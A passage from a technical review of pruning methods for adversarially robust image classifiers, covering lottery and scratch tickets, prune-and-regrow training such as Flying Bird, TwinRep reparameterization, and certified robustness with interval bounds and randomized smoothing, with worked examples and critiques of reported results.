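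Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, complain that the field has no agreed experimental setting. The studies in this dispute are a good example, since they differ in network, data, pruning rule and number of rounds. Together, they are decent evidence that robust tickets exist at around 80% sparsity in networks with millions of weights. Most of the evidence comes from PGD, but Li and colleagues also tried other attacks on their WRN-34-10 tickets. Under C&W, another gradient-based attack, the tickets were about as accurate as the dense network (between 50.37% and 50.92%, compared with 50.46%). Adversarial examples made on other networks reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did.

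### Choosing a mask that preserves training

The lottery ticket search requires training a network to find out which weights matter. Before any training, Shi and colleagues look for a mask that would make the sparse network respond to training in the same way as the dense one.

Suppose adversarial training takes one small step on an altered image x̃ with label y, using squared error as the loss. The step changes the weights, and the new weights change the network's output on an unaltered image x. To a first approximation, the output f(x) changes by

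$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \, \Theta(x, \tilde{x}) \, (f(\tilde{x}) - y), \qquad \Theta(x, \tilde{x}) = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(\tilde{x})$$

where η is the learning rate. Θ is a kernel, a number that describes how strongly learning from one image affects the output on another. If the two images depend on the same weights, Θ is large. For ordinary training, both arguments are unaltered images and the quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which theorists use to describe very wide networks. Adversarial training pairs unaltered images with altered ones, so Shi and colleagues call their version the mixed tangent kernel.

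Two networks with the same outputs and the same kernel at every moment would go through the same sequence of outputs, and one would end up as robust as the other. Shi and colleagues can't enforce this throughout training, so they match the two networks at the start and rely on their staying close. They look for the mask that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\|f(\tilde{X}) - f_m(\tilde{X}_m)\right\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\left\|\Theta(X, \tilde{X}) - \Theta_m(X, \tilde{X}_m)\right\|_F^2$$

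Here f is the dense network and fₘ is the sparse one. Each has its own adversarial examples for the N training images X, and γ sets the balance between matching outputs and matching kernels.

For example, in a linear model with two weights, both 0.5, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. If the input x = (1, 0.3) has label +1 and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the attacker's best input is x̃ = (0.9, 0.2).

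| Weights kept | Output on x̃ | Kernel Θ(x, x̃) |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| first only | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| second only | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The two weights are equal, so magnitude pruning cannot distinguish between them. Keeping the first preserves 94% of the kernel, so the smaller model will learn from this image at nearly the original speed, whereas keeping the second would almost stop it learning.

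For a real network, the method trains a temporary set of weights to lower this objective and regularly updates the mask to keep the largest ones. It then discards the temporary weights, applies the mask to the original random weights, and starts adversarial training.

Shi and colleagues also prove that the mean squared gap between the outputs of the two networks stays below 4(α + 4Cε)² throughout training, where α² is the lowest value of the objective and C limits how steeply the outputs can change with the input. They overstate this result by presenting it as a theoretical verification of the hypothesis. The proof assumes very wide, fully connected networks, and it doesn't show that α is small for any sparse mask. Even with a perfect match (α = 0), the limit is 5.76 when ε = 0.3 and C = 1, which is larger than the squared distance of 2 between the one-hot labels of two different classes.

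The experiments are more persuasive. The table compares the method with the tickets of Cosentino and colleagues on MNIST.

| Weights left | Cosentino, robust | Shi, robust | Cosentino, clean | Shi, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 60.14% | 91.21% | 98.07% | 99.13% |
| 16.9% | 59.91% | 89.30% | 97.73% | 96.58% |
| 3.6% | 48.81% | 83.60% | 95.58% | 91.74% |
| 1.8% | 38.23% | 78.66% | 92.67% | 87.69% |

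Much of the difference in robust accuracy is already present when half the weights remain, so it is weak evidence of how well each method prunes. When 16.9% or fewer of the weights remain, the new method has lower clean accuracy. Comparing it with random masks of the same sparsity is a better test. On MNIST with a convolutional network, the new method was more robust with 1% of the weights than a random mask was with 3%.

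For all of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, the kernel would have 250 billion entries. Shi and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on small networks, and for VGG-16 they kept only the diagonal entries. That version reached 46.68% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 45.87% at 95%, while Wang and colleagues' tickets reached 45.15% and 40.10%. Shi and colleagues print the two ticket figures in the wrong order. Their comparison also includes a third method that scores about 47.5%, but that score is for dense networks that Wang and colleagues trained with a ticket as the starting point.

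### Subnetworks whose weights nobody trains

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, search for a good mask for a network with random weights, then use the masked network without training its weights. They call the result a robust scratch ticket.

The search is the same as HYDRA's third step, except that the weights are random instead of trained. It uses seven-step PGD to generate the adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues got the best results when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. Magnitude pruning can't rank the weights in such a layer, so the scores alone determine which ones are kept.

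On CIFAR-10, a scratch ticket with 20% of ResNet-18's weights had only 2.08 points lower robust accuracy under 20-step PGD than the dense, adversarially trained ResNet-18, and 2.43 points lower clean accuracy. A scratch ticket with 10% of the weights of a larger network, a 32-layer Wide ResNet, had 51.39% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues' best ticket for WRN-34-10, whose weights they did train, had 50.48% robust accuracy with 20% of the weights left.

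The method fails if it keeps most of the weights, because the network is then close to the original random one and predicts little better than chance. It also fails if it keeps very few, because the network then can't fit the data. It works less well when it must remove rows or whole kernels. Fu and colleagues found no decent scratch ticket by removing channels, since a random network contains far fewer useful channels than useful individual weights.

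On ImageNet, they compared scratch tickets with a dense ResNet-18 of about the same size.

| Network | Weights | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 56.25% | 37.09% | 50.41% | 25.46% |
| Scratch ticket from ResNet-50 | 9.41 million | 53.84% | 35.24% | 46.36% | 21.99% |
| Scratch ticket from ResNet-101 | 10.62 million | 60.56% | 40.65% | 54.84% | 26.68% |

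The ticket from ResNet-101 does better, but it benefits from a much deeper architecture. A fairer comparison would be with a ResNet-101 pruned to the same size after adversarial training. Fu and colleagues made that kind of comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by running the same search on trained networks. Subnetworks of adversarially trained networks were always the most robust. Scratch tickets came second, and subnetworks of ordinarily trained networks came last.

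All these figures are Fu and colleagues' own, and scratch tickets scored much lower when Piras and colleagues retested them.

### Switching between tickets

Adversarial examples made on one scratch ticket often fail on another with a different sparsity, even if both come from the same random network. Fu and colleagues use this as a defence by picking one of six tickets at random for each input, so the attacker doesn't know which ticket will process it.

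Under 20-step PGD, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rises from 50.19% for the dense network to 63.93% with switching, while clean accuracy falls from 81.73% to 77.49%. But the PGD attack targets a randomly chosen ticket, which is often not the one the network uses to classify the attacked image. Stochastic activation pruning has the same weakness. Fu and colleagues were aware of this, so they also tried attacks that average over all six tickets.

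| Attack | ResNet-18 | 32-layer Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on one random ticket | 63.93% | 67.55% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 57.59% | 64.98% |
| PGD on averaged predictions | 59.05% | 62.10% |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% | 56.06% |

AutoAttack was not adapted to the switching between tickets, yet it lowers accuracy more than either of the two attacks that were. The adapted attacks therefore do not establish the defence's worst-case accuracy. An AutoAttack that averages over the tickets might well lower accuracy to the dense network's 46.39% or below.

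An average over random choices also overstates a defence's robustness if the attacker can try again. Suppose two of the six tickets misclassify an altered image. The table counts this as 67% accuracy, but an attacker who sends the image five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

### HYDRA's hidden subnetworks and the meaning of "inborn"

Sehwag and colleagues had already found something similar in trained networks. They trained the dense network with one loss, chose the mask with another, and skipped fine-tuning. At 50% sparsity, a network with 0% robust accuracy contained a subnetwork with 43.5%, and an adversarially trained network with 0% certified accuracy contained one with 63.6% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which there is a guarantee, proved or statistical, that no permitted change alters the answer. The 43.5% and 63.6% aren't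 comparable because certified accuracy was measured at a different perturbation budget, 2/255.

Fu and colleagues fairly conclude that the weights don't need adversarial training. But they also call the robustness of their tickets "inborn", which is misleading because the mask is found by training on adversarial examples. When every weight in a layer has the same size, the search amounts to adversarial training of a network in which each weight is either zero or its fixed starting value.

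A mask has plenty of room to store what the search has learned. Specifying which 20% of ResNet-18's 11 million weights to keep takes about eight million bits, or one megabyte. The number of possible masks is largest at 50% sparsity, where each weight contributes a full bit, so it is less surprising that HYDRA could find a robust subnetwork at that sparsity in a network with no robustness.

The quality of the tickets also depends on the attack used in the search. Fu and colleagues found that masks fitted to seven-step PGD were consistently more robust than masks fitted to single-step attacks. If the robustness came with the random weights, the choice of attack should matter much less. Every subnetwork, including the useless ones, is inborn in the weak sense that it exists before the search. The experiments do show that choosing connections can replace a good deal of weight training.

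Li and colleagues obtained one ticket's mask from a network trained with FGSM. That network had 89% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.4% under 20-step PGD. After PGD training from the original starting weights, the ticket was nearly as robust as one from a PGD-trained network, so its robustness must have come from that training rather than from the mask.

### What the search costs

The original procedure requires far too much computation for adversarial training. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, passing 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds. Each round includes a full training run, and the final subnetwork needs one more. At 100 epochs per run, that is 1,200 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 220 for HYDRA on CIFAR-10, or 120 if the dense robust network already exists. Reaching 99% sparsity would take 2,200 epochs.

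Shorter searches do surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues train for a single epoch before each round of pruning, so finding the mask takes three or four of their 240 epochs. At 90% sparsity, their VGG16 subnetwork is slightly more robust than a fully trained VGG16 that they pruned once and retrained (45.15% versus 44.36%), but about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) introduces Robust Bird, which also looks for the mask early in training, and belongs with the methods that prune as they train.

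Li and colleagues shorten the search for a ticket by using FGSM. On WRN-34-10, finding the ticket took 4.3 hours and training it for 40 epochs took 15, while training the dense network took 37.4. They put the saving at up to 49%. It comes entirely from stopping after 40 epochs, since training the ticket for 100 epochs took slightly longer than training the dense network. They don't show how well the dense network performs after 40 epochs. Their VGG-16 ticket was more robust after 60 epochs than after 100, so the dense network might also do well on a shorter schedule.

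Someone who already has a robust dense network has little reason to search for a ticket. Pruning that network takes fewer epochs than starting again, and Fu and colleagues' comparison suggests the result will be more robust. A search makes more sense when no such network exists, the target is around 80% or 90% sparsity, and a low-compute version of the search is good enough. Liu and colleagues still list efficiency and scalability as open problems, even for ordinary training. Researchers have also looked for robust tickets in language models, where each extra training run takes far more compute.

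Scratch tickets are useful on a device that must handle several tasks, because all the tasks can share one random network and each needs only its own mask, at one bit per weight. Sharing an adversarially trained network works less well. When Fu and colleagues searched for CIFAR-100 subnetworks in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the subnetwork they found at 95% sparsity was 1.68 points less robust than a scratch ticket.

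## Pruning during adversarial training

HYDRA's three stages take 220 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With a ten-step attack, every batch goes forward and backward through the network eleven times, compared with once in ordinary training. A method that finds the mask and the weights together needs only one long run. If the network stays sparse throughout that run, each training step also requires less arithmetic.

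### The prune-and-regrow cycle

Early in training, a weight's size is a poor guide to how much the finished network will need it. Prune-and-regrow methods therefore start with a provisional mask and keep correcting it. Flying Bird, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, works as follows:

1. Choose a random mask at the target sparsity.
2. Train the remaining weights adversarially for 2,000 batches.
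3. Remove a share of them, smallest first.
4. Add the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients in absolute value, and set their weights to zero.
5. Repeat from the second step, swapping a smaller share each time.

The share starts at 50%. With 45,000 training images in batches of 128, a run of 200 epochs has room for about 35 swaps.

The gradient is the only information available about a missing connection. One training step would move its weight from zero to −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient, and lower the loss by about ηg². Adding the connections with the largest gradients should therefore lower the loss fastest. HYDRA instead uses the product gθ because it restores a removed weight to its stored value θ.

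This made-up example has six possible connections, of which the network may keep three. It swaps one.

| Connection | Weight before | Gradient if missing | Weight after the swap | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| B | −0.4 | – | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.02 | – | missing | missing |
| D | missing | 0.1 | missing | missing |
| E | missing | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F | missing | 0.3 | missing | missing |

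Sparsity stays at 50% throughout. The swap itself hardly changes the network's output because it removes a weight of 0.02 and adds one of zero. By the next round, E is larger than B, so B would be the one pruned.

New connections need time to grow before the next round of pruning, but long intervals leave few chances to correct the mask. With a variant of Flying Bird, swapping connections every 100 or 10,000 batches gave about one percentage point less robust accuracy than swapping them every 2,000.

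### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 51.10% and fell to 43.61% by epoch 200. Clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline.

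The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. For this network the gap was 38.82 points, which implies robust accuracy of about 82% on the training images.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which means holding back some training images, measuring robust accuracy on them after each epoch, and keeping the network that scores highest. Chen and colleagues credit Rice and colleagues (2020), among others, with showing that it works. Sparsity might also help, because a network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise the training images.

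### Robust Bird and Flying Bird

Robust Bird chooses its pruning mask early in training. It trains the network on unaltered images and, after each epoch, records which weights magnitude pruning would keep. Once the masks from recent epochs differ in at most about a tenth of their entries, it resets the weights to their initial values, as in the lottery ticket procedure, and trains adversarially with the latest mask.

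Ordinary training found slightly better pruning masks than adversarial training did. On CIFAR-100 at 95% sparsity, its masks gave networks with 24.77% robust accuracy, compared with 24.44% when the search used PGD. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training determines the main connections sooner.

Flying Bird lets the mask change throughout training, and Flying Bird+ also lets the sparsity change. If the generalisation gap has grown in most of the last few epochs, Flying Bird+ prunes more than it regrows. If the loss on held-out images has stopped improving, it regrows more than it prunes.

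The table shows ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. "Best" is the epoch that early stopping would choose. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations over all of training, relative to training the dense network. The small dense network has as many weights as a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity.

| Network | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Robust on training images | Training operations |
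|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Small dense | 46.81% | 45.48% | 59.3% | 3% |
| Robust Bird, 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 63.2% | 17% |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 51.62% | 46.37% | 75.3% | 31% |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 68.2% | 18% |
| Flying Bird+, from 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 71.4% | 16% |
| Flying Bird+, from 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 64.4% | 9% |

At the last epoch, every smaller network is more robust than the dense one, by up to 5.7 points. At the best epoch, the largest gain is 0.6 points. Early stopping alone adds 7.5 points to the dense network, more than any of these methods adds without it. Best-epoch results are also close under AutoAttack, at 47.41% for the dense network and, at 80% sparsity, 47.55% for Flying Bird and 47.06% for Flying Bird+. Sparsity therefore reduces the need for early stopping but does little to improve robustness at the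 best epoch.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, either. The gap is 23.7 points smaller for Flying Bird+ at 90% than for the dense network, but 18 of those points come from lower accuracy on the training images. The small dense network has the narrowest gap in the table but also the lowest peak.

Flying Bird+ also produces a smaller network than its nominal sparsity implies. When it starts from 80% sparsity, the final network classifies an image with about half as many operations as Flying Bird at 80%, and slightly fewer than Flying Bird at 90%. Compared with Flying Bird at 90%, its robust accuracy is 0.7 points higher at the best epoch and 0.6 points lower at the last.

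Sparsity did not prevent robust overfitting in WRN-34-10. The dense network lost 7.90 points between its best and last epochs, and the sparse networks trained with Flying Bird lost 8.55 points at 80% sparsity and 8.11 at 90%. This may be because many weights remained. Even at 90% sparsity, WRN-34-10 keeps about 4.6 million of its roughly 46 million weights. A ResNet-18 keeps about as many at 60% sparsity, where it lost 7.62 points with Flying Bird, no better than its dense version. Overfitting eased in ResNet-18 only at higher sparsity.

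### How much regrowing adds

Flying Bird starts from a random mask whose layer rates come from a formula called Ideal Gas Quotas. Chen and colleagues also trained networks with such masks held fixed, using the same amount of training compute, so the comparison isolates the effect of regrowing. The table shows robust accuracy at the best epoch for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Mask | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
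|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without the formula | 49.32% | 47.09% | 45.64% |
| Robust Bird | 50.18% | 49.09% | 47.53% |
| Random, with the formula's layer rates | 51.12% | 49.74% | 48.82% |
| Flying Bird | 51.62% | 50.97% | 49.62% |

Better layer rates add 1.8 to 3.2 points, and regrowing adds another 0.5 to 1.2. A random mask with good layer rates beats Robust Bird, which searches for its mask. As with HARP and LAMP, how many weights each layer keeps matters at least as much as which weights it keeps.

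### Dynamic network rewiring

The method in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) sets each layer's pruning rate during training. After each epoch, it removes the smallest weights and restores the same number of connections, divided among the layers in proportion to their momentum, a running average of recent gradients. If one layer has three quarters of the total momentum and another has a quarter, the method replaces 400 removed weights with 300 in the first layer and 100 in the second. Within each layer, it restores the missing connections with the most momentum. Flying Bird chooses connections by their gradients at a single moment, so an unusual batch can more easily distort its choices.

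The loss combines unaltered images x with adversarial examples x̃:

$$\beta\left[L(\theta \odot m, x, y) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l \|\theta_l \odot m_l - z_l\|_2^2\right] + (1-\beta)\,L(\theta \odot m, \tilde{x}, y)$$

Here z is a copy of the remaining weights from the start of the epoch, and β is 0.5. The middle term comes from ADMM and discourages large changes to a weight unless they lower the loss enough. Since the mask already meets the sparsity limit, the method needs neither ADMM's projection nor its dual variable.

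At about 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the PGD accuracy of ResNet-18 from 45.33% to 47.35% and that of VGG16 from 40.62% to 43.21%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a VGG16 with 5% of its weights left had a PGD accuracy of 14.46%, compared with 13.87% for the dense network. The method can also remove whole channels, but accuracy then falls noticeably beyond about a tenth of the compression possible when pruning individual weights.

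Robust overfitting may account for some of this success. Kundu and colleagues report each network at the epoch with the highest clean accuracy on the test images. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, clean accuracy was still rising after robust accuracy had begun to fall. If the same happened to Kundu's dense networks, they were evaluated after their robust accuracy had peaked, and a fairer comparison would use each network's most robust epoch. Kundu and colleagues also used weak attacks, FGSM and PGD, running PGD for seven steps in the main tests.

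### Bayesian connectivity sampling

Flying Bird and dynamic network rewiring rank the weights to decide which to remove. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, remove a connection when training pushes its weight through zero. Each weight is a fixed sign times a trainable size φ. At every step, the size changes by

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial \phi}\left(L_{\text{adv}} - \log p(\phi)\right) + \text{noise}$$

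where L_adv is the robust loss and p is a prior, a probability distribution that favours sparse networks. The noise makes training explore many plausible networks instead of heading straight for one. In Bayesian terms, it draws samples from the networks that fit both the data and the prior.

Suppose a weight has a negative sign and a size of 0.02. If a step lowers the size by 0.03, the size becomes −0.01 and the method disconnects the weight. According to *Balance is Essence* (2023), the replacement connections are random. The method therefore never needs gradients for missing connections, whereas Flying Bird needs them at every swap. This would help on hardware that stores only the active connections.

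Özdenizci and Legenstein also trained networks with fixed random masks, some of which had the same number of connections per layer as the networks their method produced. Rewiring did better than either kind of fixed mask. This agrees with the Flying Bird comparison, where regrowing connections helped even when the layer rates were already good.

The same group has since extended this work to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save energy. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a conversion algorithm that produces sparse, robust spiking networks.

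### TwinRep: each weight as a product of two

In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) prune once, at epoch 30 of 100, and don't regrow any weights. Their method, TwinRep, prepares the network for pruning by writing each weight θ as a product uv and training both factors. After training, they multiply the factors together, so the factorization doesn't make the finished network larger.

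Let g be the gradient of the robust loss with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient is gv for u and gu for v. Weight decay, a standard penalty with strength λ, also shrinks both factors at each step:

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta(gv + \lambda u), \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta(gu + \lambda v)$$

Multiplying the new factors and dropping the terms in η² gives the change in the weight itself:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta g(u^2 + v^2) - 2\eta\lambda\theta$$

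An ordinary weight would change by −ηg − ηλθ. The product form doubles the decay and multiplies the effect of the loss by u² + v². Weight decay also makes u and v more equal in size over time, and once they are equal in size, u² + v² is 2|θ|. The loss then has the same effect on a weight of 0.5 as it would on an ordinary weight, but only a fiftieth of that effect on a weight of 0.01, while the decay is twice as strong for both.

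This difference determines which weights survive. Suppose λ is 0.0002, as in TwinRep, and the loss pulls a positive weight upwards with a constant gradient of −0.0001. An ordinary weight stops shrinking at 0.5, where decay and gradient balance. With equal factors, the change becomes

$$\Delta\theta \approx -2\eta|\theta|\,(g + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta))$$

so the weight keeps shrinking towards zero whenever the pull is weaker than λ. Decaying both factors thus acts like a penalty on the absolute value of the weight, which is known to produce sparse solutions. Li, Qiu and colleagues describe it as equivalent to weight decay on the original weights, but that alone would not push so many of them to almost zero.

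The experiments fit this account. When the researchers trained a VGG-16 for all 100 epochs and only then removed 99% of its weights, it stayed robust without fine-tuning, while the same network with ordinary weights lost most of its robustness. Multiplying the factors together before training removed the benefit, so the benefit comes from the training and not from the smaller starting weights.

TwinRep helps most at high sparsity. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it had 49.3% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 47.1% at 99%, compared with 48.2% and 40.5% for pruning ordinary weights. A variant for removing channels replaces the second factor with a matrix that mixes a layer's output channels. With 70% of the channels removed, it had 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 45.9% for TwinRep and 37.1% for ordinary weights.

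Li, Qiu and colleagues also compared their method with HYDRA and Bayesian connectivity sampling. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and 500,000 extra images, and tested against AutoAttack.

| Network and sparsity | HYDRA | Bayesian sampling | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 90% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| WRN-28-4, 90% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
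| WRN-28-4, 99% | 42.8% | 40.2% | 42.9% |

TwinRep clearly leads on VGG-16 but only matches HYDRA on WRN-28-4. Bayesian sampling matches HYDRA on VGG-16 and falls about two points behind on WRN-28-4, although its 2021 abstract claims better results than pruning methods that start from dense networks. Piras and colleagues could not get the Bayesian sampling code to work in their benchmark, so its figures have no independent check.

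Pushing so many weights to zero may itself be risky. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that heavily pruned weight matrices tend to be ill-conditioned, meaning they stretch inputs far more in some directions than in others. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.1 stretches one direction ten times as much as the other, and pruning the 0.1 flattens the second direction completely. None of the training methods described here directly limits this imbalance.

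### When a single run is worthwhile

Pruning during training makes the most sense when no robust dense network exists yet. In that case, TwinRep takes 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, less than half of HYDRA's 220. Flying Bird and dynamic network rewiring both train for 200 epochs, so they save little time unless the hardware can skip scattered zeros. The operation counts for Flying Bird are calculated as if it can. Sparse weights also don't free much memory during training, because most of the memory holds the layers' outputs.

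If a robust dense network is already available, HYDRA needs only 120 more epochs, and there is little reason to start again. HYDRA can also reuse the dense network for each pruned size, while the single-run methods, TwinRep and Flying Bird, must start over. Producing three sizes from scratch takes 460 epochs with HYDRA, 300 with TwinRep and 600 with Flying Bird.

Pruning in a single training run doesn't necessarily make a network less robust. Piras and colleagues found that Flying Bird and HARP were the strongest of the methods they retested for removing individual weights. TwinRep needs the least compute of the methods here, but in their ResNet-18 test at 99% sparsity it reached only 36.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.02% for Flying Bird. When compute is limited, it makes sense to try TwinRep first and check the result with AutoAttack before starting a longer run. Users of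 any of these methods should hold back some training images and save the most robust epoch.

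## Pruned networks with proven guarantees

An attack can only show that a network is vulnerable. If PGD finds no adversarial example for an image, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an image of an eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no adversarial example within a perturbation budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found an image within that budget that the network classified as a two. Pruning makes attack results harder to interpret, because it can change how well an attack works as well as how robust the network is.

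A certificate rules out every adversarial example within the budget. Complete methods can decide every image given enough time, but large networks usually take too long. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe image. A network's true robust accuracy is therefore at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows the whole range of permitted inputs through the network at once. It describes the values entering a layer by their centres μ and radii r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

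$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This costs about as much as running the network twice.

In this example, the input is x = (0.5, 0.2) and the budget is 0.1. One hidden neuron computes x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. Each then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network's output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. This represents the correct class's score minus the other class's, so the prediction is right when the output is positive.

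The first neuron has centre 0.6 and radius 0.15, so it lies between 0.45 and 0.75. The second has centre 0.3 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The output is then between 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 and 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The lower bound is negative, so IBP gives no guarantee. Yet no attack can succeed, because the output simplifies to 1.5x₂, which never falls below 0.15. IBP combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, although this would require x₁ to be both 0.4 and 0.6.

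The table shows what happens when we remove one weight.

| Weight removed | Output on x | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.5, from x₂ to the first neuron | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 1, from x₁ to the first neuron | −0.2 | −0.45 to 0.05 | −0.45 to 0.05 |
| 1, from x₁ to the second neuron | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

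All three removals narrow the interval, but only the last produces a guarantee. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.5 weight, which lowers the output and leaves the image uncertified. The network in the third row misclassifies the unaltered input despite its narrower interval.

Removing a weight can even widen the interval. On the same input, a neuron that computes x₁ − 6x₂ is at or below zero for every perturbation within the budget, so ReLU sets its output to zero and it adds nothing to the interval. Without the second weight, the neuron's output can range from 0.4 to 0.6.

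Because IBP takes so little computation, Gowal and colleagues use it during training. They add a loss on the worst scores that the intervals allow, and they raise the budget gradually from zero. This training makes the network's intervals tighter. Guarantees still came with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best network had 32.04% certified accuracy, which was a record at the time.

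### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee without looking inside the network. Their smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability p_A under noise with standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

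$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With two classes, the radius R reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses the network that is easiest to fool among all those with the given p_A, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change δ. After the change, that classifier still gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

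Pruning affects the radius only through these probabilities. With σ = 0.25 and two classes, p_A = 0.96 gives a radius of 0.44. If pruning lowers p_A to 0.90, the radius falls to 0.32, although the network still classifies the image correctly.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence. In HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance of error per certificate, so up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the pruned network alone, so a device must run the pruned network many times for each image. Those extra runs can easily cancel the computation saved by pruning. A network certified with interval bounds needs only one run per image.

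### HYDRA's certified results

Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA with smoothing and with two training methods that compute bounds. CROWN-IBP starts training with bounds from linear approximations and gradually switches to looser interval bounds. MixTrain uses linear approximations throughout. Both methods worked only on small networks without batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations, so Sehwag and colleagues used CNN-small, with 210,000 weights, and CNN-large, with 2.46 million.

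All the results are for a budget of 2/255. For smoothing, Sehwag and colleagues certify an ℓ2 radius of 110/255, because shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 moves it about that distance. The exact distance is 110.9/255, so an attack that shifts nearly every value by the full amount is just outside the guarantee. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with magnitude pruning first and HYDRA second in each pair.

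| Method and network | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, VGG16 | 61.1% | 59.6% / 60.7% | 56.8% / 59.9% | 44.1% / 54.4% |
| Smoothing, WRN-28-4 | 63.3% | 61.0% / 63.0% | 59.9% / 62.5% | 49.1% / 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-small | 42.0% | 42.4% / 42.9% | 40.3% / 40.0% | 17.3% / 29.5% |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large | 45.5% | 46.9% / 47.0% | 46.1% / 46.2% | 34.6% / 39.4% |
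| MixTrain, CNN-small | 46.8% | 35.3% / 41.0% | 24.0% / 38.3% | 10.0% / 24.9% |
| MixTrain, CNN-large | 47.7% | 47.1% / 49.6% | 39.3% / 45.3% | 25.8% / 35.3% |

At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's networks match or slightly exceed the certified accuracy of the dense networks in most comparisons. At 99%, every network loses certified accuracy, and HYDRA leads magnitude pruning by about 5 to 15 points.

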